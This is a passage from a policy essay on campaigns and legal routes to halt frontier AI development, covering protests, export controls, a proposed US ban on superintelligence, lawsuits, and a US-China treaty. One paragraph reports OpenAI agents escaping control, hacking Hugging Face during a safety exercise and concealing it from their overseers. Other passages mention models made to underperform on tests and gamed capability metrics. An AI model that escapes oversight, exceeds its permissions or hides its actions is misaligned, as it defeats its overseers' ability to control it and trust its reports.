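Nobody knows how much of this was due to protesters. One researcher estimated how much protests raised the probability of each outcome: 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's GM moratorium, 10 to 30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out, 5 to 25 for national bans on CFCs, and 1 to 10 for stricter international rules on CFCs. These are guesses by someone who has joined AI protests and who spent only a few hours on most of the cases. If they are roughly right, protests mattered less for the international rules than for the national and European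 restrictions.

### Whether these are the right cases

One critic of these comparisons argues that AI is more like railways than CFCs. Companies may be willing to spend tens of billions of dollars to protect AI, and governments see it as vital to national competition. The energy companies' defeat partly answers this objection, because they had €73 billion at stake.

The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making nuclear weapons, is the best counterexample to the objection about national competition. President Ronald Reagan had suggested that the Soviets were manipulating the protesters, but he later told them "I'm with you", and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Public opinion could still influence him despite the rivalry. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because both sides already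 had huge numbers of nuclear weapons and neither expected to get rich by building more.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, makes a broader objection in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which he thinks always spread eventually. The Ottoman Empire held out against the printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, but both gave in. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weak one against a pause, since most campaigners are asking for far less than two centuries.

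A ban on superintelligence is harder to win because it has to come before the technology exists, whereas people used CFCs, GM crops and nuclear power for years before restricting them. The closest parallel is research on cooling the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2021 Harvard scientists planned to test their equipment over Sweden without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people, wrote a public letter against the test. About a month later the university's advisory committee put it on hold, and it never took place. Campaigners stopped this work very early, but it was a university project with no profits to protect.

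A politician who learns from protests only that voters dislike AI might restrict harmless tools and leave the dangerous research alone. Many people who fear superintelligence think the campaigns against nuclear power and GM crops wrongly deprived the world of useful technologies. The critic who compared AI with railways therefore wants campaigners to direct politicians to the scientists and their reasons. That would have worked well for CFCs, where the scientists agreed, but scientists disagree about the dangers of AI.

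### Experts, accidents and costs

AI researchers are far more divided, so a legislator who wants to defer to experts can find one who supports almost any policy. PauseAI reports that 86% of researchers think the problem of controlling AI is real and important, but someone can think so and still oppose a halt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams, and said the risk from present models is low. He made the comment in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Others think talk of doom is itself a kind of hype for the industry, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes.

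The nearest thing to a visible accident is the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents. More than a thousand of them hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to a task in a safety exercise. They tried to hide what they were doing and told one another that it went against their instructions. Sanders cited the attack when announcing the bill, so it has had some political effect. But it injured nobody, and unlike the ozone hole, people can treat it as one company's mistake, which OpenAI can say it has fixed.

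A worse accident would probably help campaigners more, if they had already organised. The European campaign against GM crops began in the 1980s, so it was ready when opinion shifted in the late 1990s. But Yudkowsky thinks humanity would not survive the first really big accident with superintelligence, in which case campaigners could not rely on a disaster to win support.

The economic cost is probably the biggest obstacle. In March 2026, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were planning to spend a combined $650 billion, much of it on AI, and Bloomberg Law called this spending an engine of American growth. Unlike DuPont, which could sell substitutes for CFCs, AI companies have no substitute for frontier AI. Even a ban on superintelligence alone would hurt the economy, because investors are funding data centres partly in the hope of much better models, and many would stop.

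Detection is more promising. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide, so governments have a reasonable chance of noticing a large training run. Violations of the research restrictions that MIRI wants would be harder to detect, because no instrument can detect new ideas.

### How big the movement is

PauseAI UK reported in 2026 that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months. Attendance has since grown at least that fast, from about 300 people at a London march in February 2026 to about 1,000 in November, which is a doubling about every five months. But this trend is based on a handful of events, some of which other groups helped to organise. Half of the February marchers came with Pull the Plug, which is more concerned with the harm AI already does.

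PauseAI UK has described how it might win with a march of a million people. Starting from 1,000 in November 2026, attendance would have to double ten times. If each doubling took seven months, the march would reach a million in about September 2032, but hardly any movement grows at a constant rate for that long. The group expects public concern to rise as AI improves, and hopes that a serious but survivable accident would lead people to march much sooner.

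PauseAI's other plan needs about 10,000 dedicated volunteers, around 20 in each MP's constituency, who would write and ask for a meeting whenever AI came up in Parliament. The model is the American sugar lobby. One politician who crossed it recalled that the phone "did not stop ringing for the next five weeks". The plan is much more realistic than a million marchers, because few voters contact their representatives about AI at all. A volunteer in Tasmania sent a single letter and was offered a meeting. But the sugar lobby is defending people's jobs, while PauseAI's volunteers would have to work just as hard to prevent something that has not happened yet.

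PauseAI has little money. It had less than $600,000 to spend across more than 15 countries in its first three years. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. In mid-2026 the international organisation had enough money to last until October, and then heard of a donation that would keep it going for about two more months. PauseAI estimates that ControlAI's budget is about ten times as large.

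The AI industry has much more money. According to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours rapid AI development and lighter regulation, has $140 million, more than 200 times what PauseAI had raised in three years. Its main funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The network spent $8 million trying to keep Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, from winning a Democratic nomination for Congress.

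Other AI money supported regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups that wanted more regulation had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, and groups that wanted less had spent $22 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, one of the groups that wanted more. This division within the industry gives legislators who want stricter rules some protection from Leading the Future. But Anthropic wants regulation that would let it keep building AI, so the $28 million can't all be counted as support for a halt, and campaigners for a halt have to compete with both sides.

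### When companies ask for limits

DuPont's change of position helped to get rid of CFCs, so it would matter a great deal if AI companies really wanted limits. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that the companies agree on some, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The companies would set a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. They would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going past it, and a new limit would then apply. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

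This falls far short of what PauseAI or MIRI wants. The limits would control how fast companies build AI that exceeds human ability, and companies that met the conditions could continue. It also matters who would decide whether the safeguards were good enough, because companies that decided for themselves would be judging their own work while racing one another.

The proposal's metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The idea of using it came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a single number, which is useful for an agreement between rivals.

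Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. This is a serious problem because Leahy blames reinforcement learning for behaviour nobody intended, so the limit could encourage the kind of training that campaigners fear most.

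Anthropic has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, but Kaplan's objections do not depend on Anthropic's good faith. The CFC rules worked partly because breaches could be detected. A limit that companies can stay under while their models keep getting more dangerous lacks this advantage.

Some people in the AI safety community worry that companies could take over the campaign for a halt. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railways and which arguably ended up helping them suppress competition. AI companies might similarly set up a safety body, use it to shut out newcomers, and exempt their own work as safety research. PauseAI thinks the best protection is a clear demand and well-informed members. A public that only wants "something done" about AI would be much easier to satisfy with such an arrangement.

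The companies' statements are still worth taking seriously, because the companies may sincerely want everyone to slow down together and because campaigners can hold them to public promises. But companies, like voters, can express support without giving anything up. DuPont's support was believable because it stood to make money from the new rules. OpenAI's would be more believable if it backed a law that could stop its own training runs, and if Brockman stopped funding campaigns against legislators who try to regulate AI.

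## Putting a halt into national law

Most frontier AI companies are American, so American law matters most for a halt. The United States has no law that orders companies to stop training more capable AI, but its government already has some power over them, and legislators, campaigners and town councils are trying to get more.

| Route | Who acts | Authority | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|---|
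| Export controls | The US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |
| A new statute | A new federal department and prosecutors | The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Up to 20 years in prison |
| A lawsuit | A judge, at the request of private groups | California's law on unfair business practices | Fines or jail for contempt of court |
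| A data-centre moratorium | Town councils, counties or states | Planning and zoning law | Refused permits, stop-work orders and fines |

### How the government withdrew two models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI. It called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

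On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The government was worried about cybersecurity, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

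The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad. The department's regulations also treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without writing a rule for the whole industry. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review.

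The government can therefore take a frontier model away from its users almost at once, without a new law or a police raid. But the June order only restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic could keep training new ones, and by September it had released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so the department could make training harder by barring them from unreleased models, but American researchers could carry on. Export controls would also do little to stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. Because Anthropic obeyed, no court had to decide whether the order was lawful.

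Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. It did this under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Lawfare called the result de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* make the same judgement. The Center's paper adds that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

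A writer for Just Security argued that the government could not lawfully make licensing compulsory without a statute. The June order does not invoke one, so the writer expected courts to block any attempt immediately. The claim that licensing already exists in practice could still be true, because a company that needs the government's goodwill may accept a request that the government could not legally enforce.

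A halt that relied on this kind of pressure would be fragile, because the president could drop the pressure at any time. The president could also apply it selectively. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on safeguards in military uses of Claude. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. A statute would at least make the rules public and apply them to Anthropic's competitors too.

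### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 23, 2026. Under the bill, a system would count as superintelligence if it beat humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a lower threshold, under which a system would count if it matched humans across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say the best models already match humans this broadly.

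The Act would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, Roll Call reported.

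The length of the pause would therefore depend heavily on whether the president liked it, since a president could prolong it by taking years to staff the department or shorten it by hurrying through weak rules.

Another part of the Act would ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The list of six includes the ability to:

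- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

A system with just one of these would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even inside the company that made it.

Violators of Sanders and Casar's bill could face up to 20 years in prison. Their summary also lists a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. A milder bill in the U.S. Senate, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban companies from deploying advanced AI unless they gave the government information about it. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, which a company the size of Google or Microsoft could treat as a minor expense, while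 its executives would find a prison sentence harder to dismiss.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but even some groups that worry about superintelligence did not. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

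The Democrats' victory in November improves the odds a little. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again in 2027. If it passed, Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Casar now talks about a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

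### Would the Act ban AI that people already use?

In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen pointed out that the sponsors had already described current models as having two of the banned traits. They claimed in their press release that today's AI can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, the Act would outlaw models that the leading companies have already built.

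When introducing the bill, Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems. That is true, because the pause has a size threshold, but it does not address an objection to the list of traits. The ability to deceive humans is an even broader category than the two Schlangen mentions, since it arguably includes a chatbot that can bluff at poker.

A supporter could reply that the Act ought to cover some existing models. Governments ban people from keeping plutonium at home without waiting for a nuclear explosion, and a model that can do AI research may be the last step before one that nobody can control. This is a reasonable defence of the ban on automating research, but a supporter who makes it accepts Schlangen's main point, which is that the Act, unlike a ban on superintelligence alone, could take away many of today's tools. Voters who told pollsters they supported it may not have expected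 this.

The Act's wording could also cause trouble in court. American judges can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, and experts disagree about which characteristics "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a given speed-up is "great". In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was contributing to the research. Casar posted "Ban RSI" the next day. A prosecutor would still have to show that doubling the pace counted as a "great" speed-up.

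Congress could fix much of this by replacing the general descriptions with tests. For example, it could ban models that complete more than a certain share of AI research tasks without help. But companies would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. Gun manufacturers responded in a similar way to the federal assault weapons ban of 1994, which covered many rifles by listing features such as bayonet mounts. They removed the features and went on selling similar rifles.

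Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without a good reason. The Act probably has to cover recklessness, because no AI company intends to lose control of its system, and a law that punished only intentional violations would miss the conduct campaigners fear most. But if recklessness is combined with vague definitions, an engineer could go to prison for misjudging what a model might lead to.

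### Asking a court to order a halt

Public Citizen, which had helped organise the October walkout, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12 without waiting for Congress to act. It and the other nonprofits that filed the suit asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

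California law lets a judge order a business to stop any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" practice. Plaintiffs do not need a statute that mentions AI, but they must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is that AI might kill everyone in the future. In 2023 the state's supreme court made it easier for organisations to show a loss by deciding that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count.

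The hardest part will probably be persuading a judge to decide the question. California courts can refuse to apply this law when a case would require them to set complicated economic policy, and whether to stop frontier AI is an extremely complicated policy question. The leaders' warnings help to show that campaigners did not invent the danger. But the companies can answer that their leaders were asking for regulation, and that Congress has considered a ban without passing one.

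Courts have delayed a new technology before. In 1984, after a campaign group sued, a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from releasing genetically modified bacteria on a potato field. The judge found that a federal agency had approved the experiment without a proper environmental review, so the remedy was to do the review. The experiment went ahead in 1987. Public Citizen is asking for much more than a review, and even if it won, the order would bind only the companies it sued.

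### Moratoria on data centres

Local governments have more legal power over buildings than over AI. A town council can usually refuse planning permission or suspend new applications while it writes better rules. In August 2025, after residents objected to a large project, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped considering new data centres for a year. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project in the town of Jay.

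Sanders proposed a national version in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The Senate referred it to a committee. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him and talked about surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The idea appeals to people who agree on little else. Axios noted that Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres.

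These moratoria have a firm legal basis, but they are a weak way to stop AI. Most are temporary, and they apply to new buildings, so a company can keep training models in its existing data centres. It can also build elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began allowing a few again in 2022. In the meantime, developers built many just across the border in Johor, Malaysia.

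### Speech, searches and property

A federal halt would also have to respect the US Constitution, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would certainly test it.

Under the First Amendment, the government can regulate conduct much more easily than speech. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But code also makes machines do things, and courts have let the government regulate that function if it has an important reason unconnected with the ideas and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to. A ban on large training runs would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because it would be aimed at what the resulting system could do, and researchers could still write whatever they liked about it.

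A ban on publishing methods would be much harder to defend in court. Courts are extremely reluctant to let the government block a publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. If the government could barely hold back an article about hydrogen bombs, it would struggle to suppress a paper on more efficient training. This is a serious problem for MIRI's plan to restrict some research. A ban on the research itself might have a better chance, because the Supreme Court has never clearly decided whether the Constitution protects doing an experiment as well as publishing it. The government could also refuse to fund such research, but the leading companies do not need its money.

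The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. An inspector who wants to enter a data centre without the owner's consent generally needs a warrant. To get one for a routine inspection, the inspector does not need evidence of a crime, but must show a judge that the visit follows a reasonable inspection plan. Courts let inspectors enter without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, including gun dealing and mining. The AI industry might join them after years of licensing, but the Supreme Court refused to add hotels in 2015, even though cities had long regulated them. A halt could work with warrants, as long as judges issued them quickly.

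The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property that it takes, but often not for losses it causes by prohibiting a harmful use. Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s and owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value. During the Second World War, the federal government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more urgent jobs, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government did not owe the owners compensation. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment.

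A ban on training would probably be similar, especially if companies could still use their chips to run existing models. Confiscating the chips would be different. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost the government $3 billion. The government could afford that for one data centre, but buying out the whole industry would be very expensive. Letting companies keep their chips under supervision would be much cheaper.

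### What the chemical weapons law gets right

The United States has already written one worldwide ban on a dangerous technology into its criminal law. In 1998, Congress passed an act to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that prohibits making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Anyone who knowingly breaks the ban can go to prison for any number of years, or for life if someone dies.

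The act also lets international inspectors visit American chemical plants. If the owner refuses, the government has to get a warrant. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine visit, but when another country accuses a site of cheating, the government needs a criminal warrant and probable cause. Congress could copy this arrangement for data centres, but it might not satisfy other countries, since an American judge could refuse to let their inspectors in.

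The definition of a chemical weapon is harder to copy. Many ordinary chemicals are poisonous, so the act exempts those intended for peaceful purposes such as farming or medicine. With AI, the same exemption would cover nearly everyone, including a company that wanted to cure cancer but could still lose control of its system.

Even with the exemption, prosecutors stretched the act. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten a friend of hers pregnant. She put poisonous chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend got a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction. Six justices reasoned that Congress had not clearly meant to turn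 a local assault into a federal chemical weapons case. The other three would have held that Congress had no power to do so.

An AI company would get little help from *Bond*. Frontier training involves a national market in chips, electricity and software, which Congress can regulate with or without a treaty. The decision could help a student who downloaded a small model that happened to be good at deceiving people, because a judge might doubt that Congress meant to imprison someone for that. But the Act's sponsors should not rely on judges to narrow an overly broad definition. The majority in *Bond* was protecting the states' traditional role in punishing local crimes, and that reason might not apply to possession of an illegal AI model.

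### Punishing a scientist after the fact

China's treatment of He Jiankui shows both the strength and the weakness of using criminal law against a researcher. In November 2018 He announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules already prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two of his colleagues and found that the group had forged an ethics review.

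Chinese prosecutors put He Jiankui in prison without a specific law on gene editing, and his scientific reputation did not protect him. China then added a specific crime to its criminal code in 2021, with sentences of up to seven years. Evidently, a government can be enthusiastic about a technology and still punish someone who goes too far with it.

But the gene-edited twins had already been born when the authorities stepped in. He Jiankui had used a small team and kept the project largely secret, and the public found out from a journalist and from He himself. A few AI researchers could work on better training methods just as quietly. He Jiankui was released in 2022 and went back to gene-editing research.

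For gene editing, it may be enough to punish the first offender and deter the next. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, the first offense would kill everyone, so a criminal ban would have to apply earlier, while a company's system was still too weak to do much harm. This is the best argument for banning precursor systems, but it also makes the ban hard to write, because the earlier the ban applies, the more the forbidden systems resemble the ones people use every day.

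## Bringing states together and dealing with those that refuse

Even if the United States banned superintelligence, China would be unlikely to pass a matching law unless it got something in return. MIRI's draft treaty from November 2025 sets out what the two countries would have to agree on and what they would do about other countries.

### A coalition led by two rivals

Scher and colleagues would start with an Executive Council made up of the United States and China. The Council would set the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint the head of a technical body. Any new decision would need both countries' consent, and either could veto what the technical body decided. Other powerful countries might join the Council later, but a small Council can change the rules faster.

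The rules might have to change within days, for example if researchers found a training method that needed a tenth of the computing power. The head of the technical body could then lower the legal limit at once. But the new limit would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it, and a government whose companies wanted to use the method could refuse. The consensus rule also seems to let either country block a surprise inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by leaving each side free to check on the other with its own spies and satellites.

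Ordinary members would ban the work at home and help with, or at least not obstruct, "reasonable measures" against countries that stayed out. In return, unlike outsiders, they could keep using AI chips under supervision, and they might get security guarantees. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country this way. China has been building relationships that could help with this. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

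Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as Chinese territory. The draft would copy an existing arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which since 1970 has barred all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites.

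MIRI wants to build up to all this in stages, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and banned most kinds of nuclear test the same year. But they did not let each other's inspectors in until 1988, and a halt could hardly be put off for 25 years. A faster precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty. Delegates from nine governments negotiated it and several related agreements in under three months in 1921 and 1922, and it made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of warships.

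The naval treaty also shows why withdrawal matters. Japan gave notice in 1934, left two years later as the rules allowed, and built the largest battleships in history. The NPT requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. MIRI's draft would require a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to give up its AI chips or let inspectors disable them. A small country might be made to do this, but it is hard to see who could force the United States to comply.

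### Why either country might join, and why it might cheat

Suppose that, if people can control superintelligence, a country gains 10 points by building it first and loses 10 if a rival does. If both build it at about the same time, neither gains. If it escapes control, everyone dies and each country loses 100. If both halt, each scores zero. Suppose also that the risk is the same whoever builds it. The numbers are made up. The table gives country A's average score, depending on how likely A thinks a loss of control is.

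| What the two countries do | A's score if the risk is 1% | A's score if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| A secretly continues, B halts | +8.9 | −12 |
| A halts, B secretly continues | −10.9 | −28 |
| Both continue | −1 | −20 |
| A tries to continue secretly, B halts, and inspectors have an 80% chance of stopping A in time | −2.2 | −6.4 |

If A thinks the risk is 1%, it does better by continuing, whether or not B halts. If B reasons the same way, both continue and end up worse off than if they had both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

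If A puts the risk at 20%, it would rather halt if B does. It would still continue if it were sure B was cheating, because it would face the same danger either way and would at least not lose the race. So a frightened government's choice should depend on how far it trusts its rival. With these numbers, a government that puts the risk at 20% should halt if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below 60%. A government that puts the risk at 10% should halt only if that chance is below 10%. Even if MIRI is right that a 10% risk of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt, the government would also need to be very confident that its rival had stopped.

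Verification can give it that confidence, and can also deter a government that isn't frightened. The last row assumes that a country caught cheating loses 5 points, through sanctions or because its rival starts racing again. At a risk of 1%, cheating then leaves a country worse off on average if inspectors have more than about a 64% chance of catching it. Without the penalty, cheating would still leave it better off on average, so inspectors are little use unless being caught has consequences.

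For the United States, the main drawback of joining is losing its lead, which MIRI admits would happen. China is behind, so it has more to gain from stopping the race, but according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators suspect that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing. Each side could easily take the other's interest in a halt as a sign that it should keep going itself.

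The United States has more chips to cheat with than China, and its companies already have stronger models than they have released. China's government could more easily keep a secret project out of the news. China would also have reason to doubt that an American promise would last. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and a later president might still abandon it. Trump pulled out of the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and a missile treaty with Russia in 2019.

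Racing has dangers even for the leader. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* summarises a paper in which Alexandr Wang, Dan Hendrycks and Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that an American attempt to get sole control of superintelligence could provoke a Chinese cyberattack. If they are right, the prize for continuing is worth less than 10, and a halt looks better to both sides.

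### Where governments stood in late 2026

Trump mostly talks like a leader in the table's 1% column. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also rejected working with China on AI, saying "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

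His government has nevertheless started talking to China about it. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to launch an official dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed that the dialogue would meet again by November and that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the dialogue's launch on November 11, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

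The name of the dialogue is misleading. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence". When he calls for cooperation on "super intelligence", he may just mean chatbots. The White House also said that both countries had agreed to use the new term, but China's own announcement called the talks an AI dialogue (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

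The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi wanted the countries to coordinate on AI's risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that could "control or stifle" it, and the Chinese account mentions no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). But the next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". The only guardrail anyone described was keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent said the leaders wanted (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Joe Biden in 2024, covering decisions to use nuclear weapons.

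None of this limits what companies can build, but it resembles the first stage of MIRI's plan, in which governments get used to exchanging information before they give anything up. The United States is still using chips against China, however, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the main threats to the improved relationship.

Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss the risk of human extinction from AI. On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk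 to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The essay is good evidence that a Chinese official can now raise the subject safely. It is weaker evidence that China would join a halt, because it does not call for slowing down and may express only the journal's view. Chinese companies are not slowing down. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To the blogger, these companies now seem to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If Chinese leaders think the same, they may see little reason to give up human-level AI to prevent superintelligence.

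Others have tried to get all governments to agree on something smaller. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for, and to enforce the agreement. It suggested bans on letting AI copy itself without human control and on putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons. By early December 2026 governments had no such agreement, and the president of the country with the best AI opposed global rules. The deadline was probably never realistic. A ban on self-copying would still be a useful start, because a country could accept it without giving up its place in the AI race.

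### What the coalition could do short of war

If Trump or a successor changed course and the United States and China formed the coalition, a third country might still go on building more capable AI. MIRI's draft would have members try diplomacy and economic pressure first, and disruption only if those failed. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have used all of these methods, so there is a record to judge them by.

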